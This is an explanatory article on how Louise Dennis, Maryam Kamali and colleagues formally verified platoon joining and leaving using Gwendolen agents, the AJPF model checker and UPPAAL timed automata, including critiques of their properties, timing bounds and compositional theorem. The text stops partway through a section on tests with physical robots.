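# Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning by Louise Dennis and colleagues

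## Vehicle platoons and the tools used to check them

A vehicle platoon is a line of vehicles driving close together, in which a human drives the first and the others follow automatically. The followers receive radio messages when the leader brakes or speeds up. *Agent-based Autonomous Systems and Abstraction Engines* (Dennis, Aitken and colleagues, 2016) explains that this lets the vehicles safely drive close enough together that they can save fuel. *Challenges of Platooning on Public Motorways* (Bergenhem, Huang and colleagues, 2013) describes the version developed by the European project SARTRE, in which a professional driver leads in a truck or bus. The people behind may make phone calls or work, provided they can take the wheel back if the platoon breaks up.

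Formal verification uses mathematical or exhaustive automatic methods to establish that a system has stated properties. Five researchers applied it to the way vehicles join and leave a platoon. Maryam Kamali, Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher were computer scientists at the University of Liverpool, and Owen McAree and Sandor Veres were control engineers at the University of Sheffield. They first described the work in a February 2016 preprint, *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016), then published a revised and extended version under the same title in the journal *Science of Computer Programming* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2017).

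The EPSRC, a British research council, funded the work through Verifiable Autonomy, a project that Liverpool, Sheffield and the University of the West of England launched in 2014 to find ways of verifying machines that make their own decisions. Kamali is the first author of both papers. According to a post on the project's blog, *All posts by va*, McAree, Veres and Kamali were doing most of the work on convoys while it was still unpublished. Much of Dennis's contribution is in the tools, which are older than the platoon study. She and Berndt Farwer introduced Gwendolen, the language the team used to write the vehicles' decision-making programs, and she is the first author of the main paper on AJPF, the tool that checks those programs.

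### Joining and leaving

To request a place in the middle of a platoon, a car's software messages the leader, naming the position. The leader is the first vehicle, which a human drives while its software grants or refuses such requests. If the platoon has not reached its maximum length, the leader orders the vehicle behind the requested position to increase its space. That vehicle drops back until the gap ahead of it is about 17 metres, then reports this to the leader, which sends the joining car an agreement.

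The newcomer's driver now steers manually into the gap. Once the car is in the correct lane, its automatic speed controller switches on and brings it closer to the vehicle in front. When that vehicle is less than 20 metres away, automatic steering also switches on, and the newcomer sends the leader an acknowledgement. The leader then orders vehicle X to close up. After X reports that spacing is back to normal, about 5 metres, the leader confirms to the newcomer that it has joined.

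Vehicle X is always the one behind the gap, although Kamali and colleagues often call it the "preceding" agent.

The distances appear only in the preprint. They make sense for a car four or five metres long, which would have about six metres to spare at either end of a 17-metre gap. A car entering such a gap would already be within 20 metres of the vehicle ahead, so the condition on steering must matter mostly for cars that join at the rear, which may start from much further back. Joining at the rear is also simpler because no gap has to open, and the leader agrees at once if the platoon is below its maximum length and no other vehicle is joining or leaving.

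Joining a platoon is slow. In simulations by Bergenhem and colleagues, a car joining from the side took 22 seconds when the platoon kept 10-metre gaps and 60 seconds when it kept 5-metre gaps, presumably because a tighter platoon has to open up further first. Trucks took 24 and 75 seconds respectively.

To leave the platoon, a driver makes a request and the car waits for the leader's authorisation. It then drops back from the vehicle in front until it reaches the maximum spacing, switches speed and steering to manual, changes lane and sends an acknowledgement. Kamali and colleagues leave out the details of how the car communicates with its driver, but note that a real vehicle would need a device that lets the driver take back control and shows whether the car is still in the platoon.

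From these procedures the team drew five requirements for the decision-making software, three for joining and two for leaving:

1. A vehicle must start to join, that is, change lane, only after the leader has confirmed.
2. Before autonomous control comes on, the joining vehicle must approach the vehicle in front, in the correct lane.
3. Automatic steering must come on only once the joining vehicle is close enough to the vehicle in front.
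4. Except in an emergency, a vehicle must not leave without the leader's authorisation.
5. A vehicle with authorisation to leave must keep autonomous control on until it has reached the maximum allowable spacing.

The second requirement is loosely worded. The sensible reading is that the car first gets into the correct lane, then switches to automatic speed control, and switches to full automatic control once it is close enough. The requirement can hardly mean that all automation stays off until the car has closed up, because the procedure uses the automatic speed controller to close the gap.

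All five concern a single vehicle, and a platoon in which every vehicle obeys them could still become unsafe. In an example from the journal article, a car about to leave has dropped back from the vehicle ahead, while the vehicle behind it has dropped back to let a newcomer in. If the car leaves before the newcomer arrives, the two gaps merge into one. With 17 metres on each side, plus the length of the departed car, the merged gap would be nearly 40 metres, which may exceed the largest distance the platoon permits. If the platoon then tries to close the gap, the vehicles behind could drive into the newcomer as it changes lane. Kamali and colleagues avoid this problem by having the leader block simultaneous joining and leaving.

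### The software in each vehicle

Each vehicle's software has three layers. The bottom layer, which the team call the Physical Engine, consists of continuous controllers that read the sensors and constantly adjust speed and steering. The top layer is an agent that decides when to request a place in the platoon, when to begin the lane change and when to hand steering over to the controllers. An abstraction agent between these layers translates in both directions.

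Suppose the measured distance to the vehicle in front falls from 26 metres to 23 and then to 19. The abstraction agent turns these numbers into a yes-or-no fact, "close enough to join", which becomes true when the distance drops below 20 metres. The decision-making agent responds with an instruction to switch on automatic steering, and the abstraction agent converts that into a command for the controllers. Dennis and colleagues use this layer because sensors produce continuous values while agent languages work with discrete logical statements, and because the readings often arrive faster than an agent program can process them.

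The division also determines what a check of the decision-making agent can cover. If a faulty sensor or a badly chosen threshold produced a false "close enough", the agent would switch the steering on too early without breaking any rule in its own program. Kamali and colleagues set out to verify the decisions and left the controllers to the standard methods of control engineering.

### Model checking

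Testing a program means running it on some inputs and checking the outcome, which is fast but can miss errors. A model checker automatically explores every run that the program, or a model of it, allows. Theorem proving is also exhaustive but usually requires an expert. For these reasons, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011) chose model checking in *Model checking agent programming languages*, although its automation takes a lot of computing time and memory.

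A toy model of the joining car shows how the checker works. The car has two facts, "the leader has agreed" and "the lane change is done", which are both false at the start, and one rule, which is to change lane only if the leader has agreed. The leader can agree first, and then the car can change lane, so the checker reaches three of the four possible combinations of these facts. It never reaches the one in which the car has changed lane without an agreement, so the statement "the car is never in the platoon's lane without an agreement" holds on every run. If the programmer deletes the condition from the rule, the checker finds a violation after one move and prints the run that led to it, which shows the programmer where to look.

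If we restore the rule but allow the leader to withdraw an agreement, the forbidden combination occurs again: the leader agrees, the car changes lane, and the leader then withdraws the agreement. A tester who only tried a cooperative leader would have missed this. The car may not be at fault, though, so it is probably better to check that the car never *starts* a lane change without an agreement. Much of the work in model checking is deciding exactly what to check and which events the model should allow.

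The other difficulty is size. Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible combinations, so twenty facts allow more than a million.

"The car never starts a lane change without an agreement" is a safety property, which states that something bad never happens. A car that does nothing satisfies it, and would also satisfy the three joining requirements. Designers therefore also need liveness properties, which state that something required eventually happens, for instance that a car with an agreement eventually changes lane. A run that violates a safety property does so at a definite point. To refute a liveness property, the checker has to find a run that continues forever without the required event, typically one that loops. In formulas, □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually", so □¬p means that p never happens, and □(p → ◇q) means that whenever p holds, q holds then or later.

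### Agents with beliefs, and automata with clocks

The decision-making agents follow the BDI (belief, desire and intention) model. Beliefs are statements that the program currently holds to be true, such as "the leader has agreed". Desires, or goals, are what it has to bring about, such as membership of the platoon. Intentions are the tasks it is currently carrying out to reach those goals, and a library of plans determines which task suits which beliefs and goals. Beliefs, desires and intentions are all stored as data in the running program, where a checker can inspect them. The checker can therefore test properties that involve beliefs as well as actions, such as whether the car ever changes lane without believing that the leader has agreed.

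Basic BDI agents do not learn from experience or invent new plans. Kamali and colleagues count this as a drawback of the approach in general. For verification it is more helpful than limiting, because the program stays the same after it is checked.

Gwendolen is a BDI language. In *Gwendolen*, Dennis and Farwer presented it as a way to test a toolkit for building other agent languages, "not intended for use as an actual programming language", but by 2016 it was running simulated cars. AJPF, short for Agent Java PathFinder, extends an existing model checker for Java programs to handle statements about an agent's beliefs, goals and actions. It works directly on the agent program, so no separate model of the program is needed.

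AJPF cannot measure time. A requirement that a lane change "eventually" happens sets no deadline, and on a motorway the change may come far too late. For timing, the team used timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks that limit when each transition may happen. For example, Kamali and colleagues assume that a lane change takes 15 to 25 seconds. An automaton can represent this with a state "changing lane" and a clock that starts from zero on entry. A condition on the transition to "lane changed" blocks it until the clock reads 15, and a limit on the state prevents the automaton from staying there beyond 25. The transition can happen at any moment in between, and a checker has to account for all of these moments.

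The checker for these diagrams is UPPAAL, which Uppsala University and Aalborg University developed jointly. *A Tutorial on Uppaal 4.0* (Behrmann, David and Larsen, 2006) introduces the tool. UPPAAL handles networks of automata, with one automaton for each component of a system. When one automaton sends a signal over a channel and another receives it, both change state at the same instant, so the leader sending an agreement and the newcomer receiving it are a single event. UPPAAL can check whether a car always finishes joining within a given number of seconds. The network does not represent the beliefs and intentions behind the car's decisions, so the team still needed AJPF for the agent program.

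## Checking the program that makes each vehicle's decisions

A Gwendolen plan has three parts. The trigger is the event that prompts the plan, such as a new goal. The guard lists what the agent must or must not believe for the plan to apply. The body lists the steps to carry out. In their journal article, Kamali and colleagues print six plans for joining a platoon. All six have the same trigger, the goal of joining, so the guards determine which one runs.

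The plan for requesting a place applies when the car has this goal but does not believe the leader has agreed. The plan sets speed and steering to manual, sends the leader a request and waits for an agreement. The lane-change plan applies once the car believes the leader has agreed, as long as it does not yet believe it has changed lane and is not adjusting its spacing. This plan keeps both controls on manual, issues the instruction to change lane and waits until the car believes the change is complete. Three more plans switch on the automatic controls, and the last one reports success to the leader and waits for confirmation.

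The goal stays active until the agent can infer that it has joined. Whenever a plan ends before that point, the agent takes the first plan whose guard matches its current beliefs. If all goes well, each plan runs at most once. If the leader revokes its agreement partway through, the guard of the request plan becomes true again, so the car returns speed and steering to manual and asks for a new agreement. The printed plans suggest that this may not happen immediately, because an agent waiting for a lane change to finish would look for another plan only after the wait. However, the listing is an excerpt, and other parts of the program may handle this case.

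Even short programs of this kind can go wrong when two plans apply at once. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis describes an agent with one plan to stop for obstacles and another to follow a path. If the path plan has priority, the agent keeps going when it detects both a path and an obstacle. Dennis says mistakes like this are typical of what the method finds.

### The seven properties

Property 1 concerns the lane-change plan. With the names shortened, it is:

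□(G *member* → (¬D *change lane* W B *agreed*))

G marks a goal of the agent, D an action it performs and B a belief, while W means "unless". The formula means that a car with the goal of joining the platoon does not start a lane change unless it believes that the leader has agreed. If the agreement never arrives, the car must never start. The □ at the front makes the rule apply at every moment, so a car that has lost its agreement needs a new one before it can start another lane change.

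As with a false "close enough" belief, a car that wrongly believed it had an agreement could change lane without violating property 1. The method allows this by design. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) argue in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* that it is most crucial to establish that an agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe.

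The table matches the seven properties printed in the paper to the five requirements for joining and leaving. Kamali and colleagues explicitly link only property 1 to a requirement, so the other matches are an interpretation of the formulas.

| Property | In words | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A car that wants to join does not start a lane change unless it believes that the leader has agreed. | 1 (agreement before lane change) |
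| 2 | If it never believes that the leader has agreed, it never starts a lane change. | 1 |
| 3 | If the leader eventually agrees to its request and it is not yet in the right lane, it eventually starts a lane change. | None |
| 4 | If it never believes that it has changed lane, it never switches on automatic speed control. | 2 (correct lane before automatic control) |
| 5 | If it never believes that the leader has agreed, it never switches on automatic speed control. | None directly, but close to 1 |
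| 6 | If it never believes that it is close enough to the vehicle in front, it never switches on automatic steering. | 3 (close enough before automatic steering), and the approach in 2 |
| 7 | If a car that wants to leave never believes that the leader has agreed, it never switches off automatic speed control. | 4 (authorisation before leaving) and 5 (full spacing before manual control), both in part |

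Property 3 is the only liveness property in the table. It rules out a car that satisfies all the others by doing nothing. Even a car that never sent a request would fail it, because the formula requires a lane change unless a request goes unanswered, and the car cannot start a lane change without an agreement.

Property 7 covers less than the related requirements. A departing car has to hand back both speed and steering, but the formula mentions only the speed controller, so a program that released the steering too early would pass. The formula also has no exception for emergencies, although requirement 4 does. Since the property held, either the program has no emergency exit that switches off speed control without the leader's agreement, or nothing in the check triggered it.

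The timing of the leader's agreement to a departure is also unclear. In the leaving procedure, the car waits for authorisation and then drops back. In a note on property 7, however, Kamali and colleagues say the leader sends the agreement only after the car reports that its spacing has increased. If so, a single belief represents both permission and sufficient spacing, which is why one formula can relate to two requirements. The part about spacing then depends on the leader behaving correctly, which a check of the follower's program cannot establish.

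### Acting too early

Property 1 fixes an order of events, with the agreement first and the lane change second. Properties 2 and 4 to 7, as printed, have a weaker form. Property 6, for example, is:

□(G *member* ∧ ¬B *close enough*) → □¬D *steering on*

The part before the arrow is true only of runs in which the car never acquires the belief "close enough". Suppose a car switches on automatic steering 60 metres behind the next vehicle and comes within 20 metres ten seconds later. The car then acquires the belief, which makes the part before the arrow false and the whole formula true, even though the car has broken requirement 3.

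Kamali and colleagues note that these properties can also be written with the "unless" operator, and that they print a particular instance of each for brevity. With this operator, Property 6 would be □(G *member* → (¬D *steering on* W B *close enough*)), which the car in the example violates. They do not say which form they gave to AJPF.

How much the difference matters depends on what can happen in the model that supplies the agent's inputs, which Kamali and colleagues do not discuss. A program's actions cannot depend on whether a belief will arrive later, so if it acts too early in one run, it also does so in every other run that is identical up to that moment. If the belief never arrives in one of those runs, the weaker formula is false there and the checker finds the mistake.

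The team's final model includes failed lane changes, so the printed version of property 4 probably detects a car that switches on speed control too early. Property 6 is more doubtful, because a failed lane change is the only vehicle failure that Kamali and colleagues mention including. A car that changes lane successfully may therefore always get close enough to the vehicle in front eventually. If so, property 6 as printed would hold even for a program that switched on the steering as soon as the car was in the lane, however far away the vehicle in front was. The version with "unless" would not hold for that program.

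### Standing in for the rest of the world

The agent's next step depends on messages from the leader and facts from the sensors, so AJPF needs a simplified model of the agent's environment, which includes the vehicle, the driver and the other agents. In their 2013 paper, Dennis and colleagues recommend exploring all possible combinations of inputs, so that the results hold whatever information reaches the agent, without assumptions about how the world behaves.

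Kamali and colleagues found this infeasible for the platoon. The joining plans printed in the paper test six beliefs that depend on the leader's messages or the vehicle's responses. Six yes-or-no inputs have 64 combinations, and the agent checks for new information after every step, so three checks allow more than 260,000 sequences of inputs. Many of these sequences lead to the same state, which saves some work, but the number still grows quickly.

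AJPF is also slow. A Gwendolen program runs on an interpreter written in Java, and AJPF has to explore the execution of both. Kamali and colleagues estimate that AJPF is at least ten times slower than the Java model checker it extends, which is already relatively slow. They used it anyway because they considered it important for certification to verify the actual program that runs in each vehicle.

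They therefore built the environment model by hand from two automata, one for messages to and from the other agents and one for the vehicle's responses to commands. These supply only inputs that make practical sense, such as an agreement that follows a request, so the check does not cover completely unanticipated inputs. The model also has no clocks, so a reply may take any amount of time, and it leaves out communication failures. Kamali and colleagues say that with more computing resources they could relax these expectations and check the agent in increasingly unlikely scenarios.

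Dennis later described the platoon's environment model as "unstructured", a term she uses for models with random inputs. But the journal article covers this in much more detail and gives reasons for rejecting random inputs, so it is probably more reliable.

The published running times are also inconsistent. In the preprint, Kamali and colleagues report that verifying the agent took about 12 hours. In the journal version, they give about 20 minutes for what they describe as the same arrangement of two automata, but their conclusion still mentions 12 hours for some agent properties, "as we have seen". They do not explain the change. The 12 hours may be left over from the preprint, or some properties may have taken that long. The difference matters in practice because a programmer can repeat a 20-minute check after every code change but has to run a 12-hour check overnight.

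### The lane change that always worked

The team's first model of the environment reported that a lane change had succeeded whenever the agent instructed one. Real drivers sometimes fail to change lane, for instance when another car is in the way, and the agent had no plans for that. AJPF did not reveal the gap because the situation never arose in the model.

The lane-change plan printed in the paper ends with the agent waiting for the belief that the car has changed lane. If that belief never comes and no other plan takes over, the agent waits forever.

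The team discovered the problem when they ran the agent in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator they had connected to their vehicle controllers. They corrected the environment model and then the agent. Kamali and colleagues conclude that they can be sure of the agent's decisions as long as the environment model is correct. They cannot establish that through formal verification, so they rely on simulation and tests with physical vehicles.

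The first model left out a possible behaviour of the real system. A sound environment model has to be an over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything the real surroundings can do and possibly more. Extra behaviours can cause false alarms, which a programmer can investigate, but missing ones hide real errors. The theorem the team uses to combine its two sets of results also assumes an over-approximation.

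To expose the missing plans, AJPF would have needed another liveness property as well as a better environment model, for example that after a failed lane change the car eventually tries again or gives up. An agent that waits forever after a failed lane change satisfies all seven printed properties, because it has started the lane change, as property 3 requires, and never switches on anything too early. The seven are only a sample of the properties the team checked, so the full set may have included one like this.

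### Monitoring the assumptions at run time

A simulation reveals a wrong assumption only if someone simulates a situation in which that assumption fails. Ferrando, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues therefore developed a check that can continue once the vehicle is in use, described in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (2018). They write down the assumptions about the environment once, in a notation for permitted sequences of events. From this they generate both the environment model for AJPF and a monitor, a program that observes the agent's actual inputs and actions and reports any event that the assumptions exclude.

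Their example is a cruise control with four inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating. Without assumptions, all 16 combinations are possible at every step. The team then assumed that the driver never brakes and accelerates at the same time, and accelerates only when it is safe. Together these assumptions rule out six combinations.

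Dennis and colleagues checked whether, once the car believes it is safe, it keeps returning to a state in which it believes that it is safe or that it is braking. AJPF explored 4,906 states in 32 minutes and 17 seconds without the assumptions, and 1,677 states in 8 minutes and 22 seconds with them.

A modified version of the program shows the risk of saving time in this way. The original cruise control does not accelerate when doing so is unsafe, even if the driver presses the pedal. Ferrando and colleagues removed this restriction, along with the program's ability to brake against the driver's wishes, because many people think an autonomous vehicle should not overrule its driver. The new program fails the check when no assumptions are made, since a driver who keeps accelerating in unsafe conditions can prevent the car from ever braking. It passes under the assumptions because they exclude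 such a driver from the model.

In a motorway simulation, accelerating when it was unsafe could crash the modified car. The monitor logged a violation at the moment of the unsafe acceleration. It did not prevent the crash, because it only reports that the car has left the conditions under which the proof holds. Dennis lists possible responses, including recording the violation for later analysis, handing control to a human and entering a fail-safe mode. Handing over control would be difficult in a platoon like SARTRE's, where the person in a following car may be on the phone.

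In *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found that monitoring took an average of about half a millisecond per event and barely changed memory use. They also repeated the cruise-control check with a slightly different pair of assumptions, which reduced it from 7,378 states and 12 minutes and 7 seconds to 2,947 states and 4 minutes and 33 seconds. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher, Dennis and colleagues (2025) criticised the usual separation between checks during development and checks during operation, arguing that it produces fragmented safety arguments that cannot adapt when the system changes.

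Ferrando and colleagues tested their monitors on the cruise control and on a simulated Mars rover, but not on the platoon. The 2021 version can express the assumption that caused the trouble in the platoon, which is that an instruction to change lane leads to the belief that the lane has changed. Detecting a violation may be harder than it was for the cruise control. Pressing the accelerator in unsafe conditions is an event, so the monitor can reject it as soon as it occurs, but a failed lane change may produce no event, and without a deadline a monitor cannot distinguish it from a slow one.

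## Checking the platoon's timing and combining the results

Each of the seven AJPF properties concerns the program in a single vehicle, but whether there is room for a newcomer depends on the programs in the newcomer, the leader and vehicle X. Although AJPF can run several agents together, each extra agent multiplies the combinations of beliefs and messages it has to explore. Kamali and colleagues considered it infeasible to verify a whole platoon this way.

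It would be easier to check each program separately, for instance to show that the leader never sends an agreement unless it believes a space has opened. Dennis objects that such results show little about how the whole system behaves. They also leave out time, which AJPF cannot measure.

UPPAAL can handle several vehicles and their timing, but it checks a model rather than the program that runs in the car. The team had to model the radio link and the vehicle controls anyway, because they lacked detailed implementations. They therefore used AJPF for the agent programs and UPPAAL for the coordination between vehicles, and gave a theorem to justify combining the results.

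### Splitting each requirement

A single logic could in principle cover both timing, using clocks, and each agent's beliefs and intentions, using operators. Kamali and colleagues outlined the structure of such a logic but did not build a checker for it, because their requirements never nest timing with beliefs or intentions. A typical requirement might be ◇≤5 *finish* ∧ B *started*, which means that the manoeuvre finishes within five seconds and the car believes that it has started. None had the form ◇≤5 B *started*, where the deadline applies to the belief.

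Each requirement φ therefore separates into φa, which concerns one agent's beliefs, goals and actions, and φt, which concerns timing and coordination. The method could not handle a rule that combines belief with timing, such as "within two seconds of the leader withdrawing its agreement, the car must believe that the leader has withdrawn it", though a designer might well want one.

Theorem 1 is about a system S with two vehicles:

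S = V₁ ∥ A₁ ∥ Comms₁₂ ∥ A₂ ∥ V₂

A₁ and A₂ are the decision-making agents. V₁ and V₂ are timed automata for everything else in and around each vehicle, and Comms₁₂ is a timed automaton for the messages between them. The sign ∥ means that the components run side by side, and ⊨ means that a system satisfies a property. A prime marks a simplified version: V₁′, V₂′ and Comms₁₂′ have no clocks, while A₁′ and A₂′ have no beliefs or intentions and keep only the agents' inputs and outputs. The theorem states that if

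- (a) V₁′ ∥ A₁ ∥ Comms₁₂′ ⊨ φa,
- (b) V₂′ ∥ A₂ ∥ Comms₁₂′ ⊨ φa, and
- (c) V₁ ∥ A₁′ ∥ Comms₁₂ ∥ A₂′ ∥ V₂ ⊨ φt,

then S ⊨ φa ∧ φt. AJPF establishes (a) and (b), and UPPAAL establishes (c).

The first of the proof sketch's three steps is that removing clocks gives an over-approximation, in which a lane change that takes 15 to 25 seconds can take any length of time. If φa holds on all the untimed runs, it therefore holds on the timed ones, although AJPF may report violations that real timing would rule out.

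Second, agent properties are local. Since φa refers only to what one agent believes and does, a result about A₁ still holds when the second vehicle is added. Besides the removal of clocks, this step requires Comms₁₂′ to supply every message that A₂ could send, because A₂ is absent from (a). The team's environment model supplies only messages that make practical sense, so the step assumes that these include everything the other vehicles might send.

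Third, the agents add no delay. Kamali and colleagues argue that an agent's internal computation is fast and its program contains no timing constraints, so replacing A₁ with A₁′ leaves the timing unchanged. *Compositional Verification* (Trélat, 2025) restates the theorem for any number of vehicles and explicitly assumes that the agent's steps are instantaneous and that the full and reduced agents have the same timing. That seems reasonable when the manoeuvres take tens of seconds.

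Theorem 2 covers the opposite direction for timing. If S satisfies φt, so does the version with reduced agents. Any timing violation that UPPAAL finds is therefore a real violation in S, whereas AJPF can produce false alarms.

Both theorems depend on A₁′ and A₂′ being faithful. Many of the UPPAAL properties concern the order of messages as well as their timing, so the reduced agent must keep every sequence of inputs and outputs that the program can produce.

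### Reducing the agent to an automaton

The agent has 28 beliefs, 14 actions and messages, and 12 goals. Only 22 of the beliefs, actions and messages are inputs or outputs, and the rest is internal. As AJPF explores the program it builds a graph of states, and the team's algorithm shrinks this graph in three stages:

1. It strips the internal beliefs and intentions from every state and turns what remains into plain labels.
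2. It removes states that now have no labels, connecting the states before them directly to the states after them.
3. It merges states that have the same labels and the same outgoing transitions.

Suppose the agent sends a request, passes through three internal bookkeeping states, and then receives an agreement. The first stage removes all the labels from the bookkeeping states, and the second removes the states themselves, which leaves a request followed by an agreement.

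The team then applied two further reductions repeatedly until the number of states stopped falling, and built the final automaton by hand.

| Stage | States | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| AJPF's graph of the program | 1,396 | 2,361 |
| After removing 650 empty states | 746 | not given |
| After merging duplicates | 174 | 519 |
| After the two further reductions | 89 | 560 |
| After repeating them | 34 | not given |
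| UPPAAL automaton, built by hand | 29 | not given |

Kamali and colleagues expected at least 22 states because the manoeuvres are sequential and involve separate events. The result is therefore close to the minimum.

Merging true duplicates is safe, because whatever can follow one can also follow the other. One of the further reductions is less clearly safe. It is described as merging states whose successors carry the same labels, but successors with the same labels can still lead to different outcomes, for instance if a lane change can fail after one but not after the other. If the reduction discards the state that leads to the failure, the automaton no longer includes that failure. The team illustrate this reduction with an example but do not prove that it preserves the agent's behaviour.

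The manual step is harder to assess. It partly involved changing the format, since one AJPF state can record both a new belief and an action, whereas UPPAAL requires a separate location for each signal. That change alone would have increased the number of states, but the number fell from 34 to 29, so the team must also have merged or left out something. Dennis later wrote that the simplified agent lacks many implementation details and edge cases for unexpected behaviour, such as receiving an agreement that the car never requested.

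This omission is probably harmless in the UPPAAL model, because the leader sends an agreement only in response to a request. It would matter if a real leader sent a message twice or to the wrong car. The AJPF environment model has the same restriction, so neither checker seems to have covered this case.

The two checks also share a source of error, the environment model. AJPF built its graph of 1,396 states by running the agent in this model, so the graph contains only behaviour that can occur there. The team's first environment model left out failed lane changes, so an automaton extracted using that model would have left them out too.

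In the preprint, Kamali and colleagues linked the two models differently. They wrote the UPPAAL model by hand, expressed its untimed behaviour as formulas, and used AJPF to check that the agent program satisfied them. This is the right check, because a program that satisfies the formulas does nothing they forbid. How much it proves depends on how completely the formulas describe the automaton, and the preprint does not list them. The journal article does not mention repeating this check on the 29-location automaton. An automatic comparison with the 34-state version would also have helped, and should have taken little computation for automata this small.

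Dennis, Fisher and Webster had already fully automated translation for other tools. In *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, they extended AJPF to export its graphs to Spin, a widely used general model checker, and Prism, which handles probabilities. They acknowledged that this could complicate certification, since an authority might have to approve each tool separately and then the combination, but they preferred automatic translation to having people simplify the program by hand. Kamali and colleagues listed fully automating the link to UPPAAL as a next step. By 2021 another group had written a program that translates its own multi-agent platooning plans into UPPAAL's format, but that program does not validate the automaton that the Liverpool and Sheffield team built from their Gwendolen program.

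### The model of the platoon

The UPPAAL model consists of a leader and three other vehicles. Each of the three has two automata, one for the reduced agent and its messages, and one for the vehicle and its surroundings. The agent automaton has an idle location and four groups of locations, for joining, leaving, changing the spacing and switching the steering. A clock called *process_time* measures how long the agent takes to achieve a goal.

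The durations come from engineering analysis of the controllers. A lane change takes 20 ± 5 seconds, while changing the spacing and approaching the vehicle in front each take 10 ± 5 seconds. Switching the steering or returning the speed to manual control is immediate. In the model, vehicles always adjust their spacing and approach in time, but a lane change can fail.

After sending an agreement, the leader waits a limited time for the newcomer's acknowledgement, in case the newcomer fails to join. On the stated figures, the limit is 55 seconds, the sum of the maximum times for changing the spacing (15 seconds), changing lane (25 seconds) and approaching (15 seconds). Only the lane change and the approach remain when the leader sends the agreement, so the newcomer needs at most 40 seconds and has 15 to spare. If no acknowledgement arrives in time, the leader orders vehicle X to close the gap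 and becomes available for the next request.

UPPAAL checked the properties in less than three seconds. Kamali and colleagues attribute this speed to the leader handling one request at a time, which leaves few ways for events to overlap. They add that the same check works for a platoon of any length if the user adds more vehicles to the model, but each run covers only one length, so the result for three followers does not prove that the properties hold for ten. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) extends the model to represent road space and uses four followers.

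### Properties 8 to 12

The journal article continues the numbering from the AJPF properties:

8. When a car has received an agreement and is ready to change lane, vehicle X has already increased its space.
9. Whenever a car is waiting for an agreement to join in front of vehicle X, X eventually increases its space.
10. When a car has completed joining, vehicle X has returned to normal spacing.
11. When a car has completed joining, between 50 and 90 seconds have passed.
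12. When a car has completed leaving, between 30 and 50 seconds have passed.

Property 8 matters most for safety. For a newcomer a3 and vehicle X as a2, it is:

A□ ((a3.*ready to change lane* ∧ *leader's joining position* = 2) → (a2.*increase ordered* ∧ a2.*spacing done*))

The A means "on all paths". The formula refers to two vehicles and the leader, so checking one agent could not replace it.

Kamali and colleagues' description of property 10 is broader than their formula. They say the leader eventually orders X to close up after any joining request, unless the newcomer is last in line, but the formula covers only joins that succeed. The leader automaton also closes the gap after a failed lane change, though property 10 would still hold if it did not.

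Properties 10 and 11 would also pass if a mistake in the model prevented every car from finishing a join. The 2018 study ruled out such a mistake in its extended model by using UPPAAL to confirm that a car can finish joining and leaving. UPPAAL also confirmed that the model never reaches a state from which nothing further can happen.

### Adding up the durations

Kamali and colleagues explain the bounds in properties 11 and 12 as sums of the individual steps. They count the wait for the leader's confirmation as another change of spacing, because vehicle X closes up first.

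| Step | Joining (seconds) | Leaving (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for agreement while the spacing increases | 5–15 | 5–15 |
| Changing lane | 15–25 | 15–25 |
| Approaching the vehicle in front | 5–15 | none |
| Waiting for the leader's confirmation | 5–15 | 0 |
| Sum of the stated durations | 30–70 | 20–40 |
| Bounds that UPPAAL verified | 50–90 | 30–50 |

The upper bounds are compatible with the sums, because a join that never takes more than 70 seconds never takes more than 90 either. The lower bounds are incompatible, because with the stated durations a car could join in 30 seconds, and UPPAAL would report this as a violation of property 11. The model that passed the check must therefore differ from the description.

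Both ends of each range exceed the sum by exactly five seconds per action, with four actions in joining and two in leaving. The model may let each action last from its middle value to ten seconds more, so that a lane change takes 20 to 30 seconds instead of 15 to 25. Or it may add message delays, which the agent automaton includes but the article does not quantify. Kamali and colleagues do not explain the difference. The 2018 study verified almost the same bounds, also without an explanation.

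This does not affect the order of events in properties 8 to 10, but it means that 50 and 90 seconds are not reliable predictions for a real platoon. The team treat the durations as parameters that a user can adjust for different vehicles, provided the bounds change with them. The SARTRE simulation in which a car took 60 seconds to join a platoon with 5-metre gaps does not help in choosing between the two ranges, since 60 lies within both.

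### No lane change before there is room

As an example, Dennis and colleagues combine AJPF's result about starting a lane change with property 8 from UPPAAL to conclude that a car never starts to join unless there is room.

Theorem 1 guarantees only that both results hold in the same system. To reach the conclusion, they need a third statement between them:

1. If the car starts a lane change, it believes that the leader has agreed (property 1).
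2. If the car believes that the leader has agreed, it has received a real agreement that is still in force.
3. If the car has received such an agreement, vehicle X has made room (property 8).

Dennis describes the AJPF result in terms similar to property 2, which is too weak here. The first statement therefore has to be property 1, including its "unless" clause.

The second statement requires beliefs to match facts. Suppose a faulty radio delivers an agreement meant for another car. The recipient believes it and changes lane, which satisfies property 1. Property 8 also remains true in the UPPAAL model, which does not include misdirected messages. But vehicle X has not moved, and the car is steering towards a gap of about 5 metres, roughly its own length.

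An old agreement could have the same effect. If a driver takes so long that the leader gives up and closes the gap, a car that still believes it has the leader's agreement can start another lane change without violating property 1. To prevent this, the leader would have to tell the car that the agreement is over, and the car's program would have to drop the belief.

AJPF could check part of the second statement, that the program acquires the belief only from a message and drops it when the leader withdraws the agreement. Whether the message came from the leader and whether a withdrawal arrives in time depend on the radio link, which both models assume is reliable.

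## What the results mean for vehicles on real roads

The decision-making program that AJPF checked also drove the simulated cars in TORCS, and the team later ran it on physical robots. In January 2017, Verifiable Autonomy posted a video of a test with three Jaguar rovers, which are outdoor robots, not cars. A leader and one follower formed the initial platoon, and a third rover, controlled by an agent, joined them.

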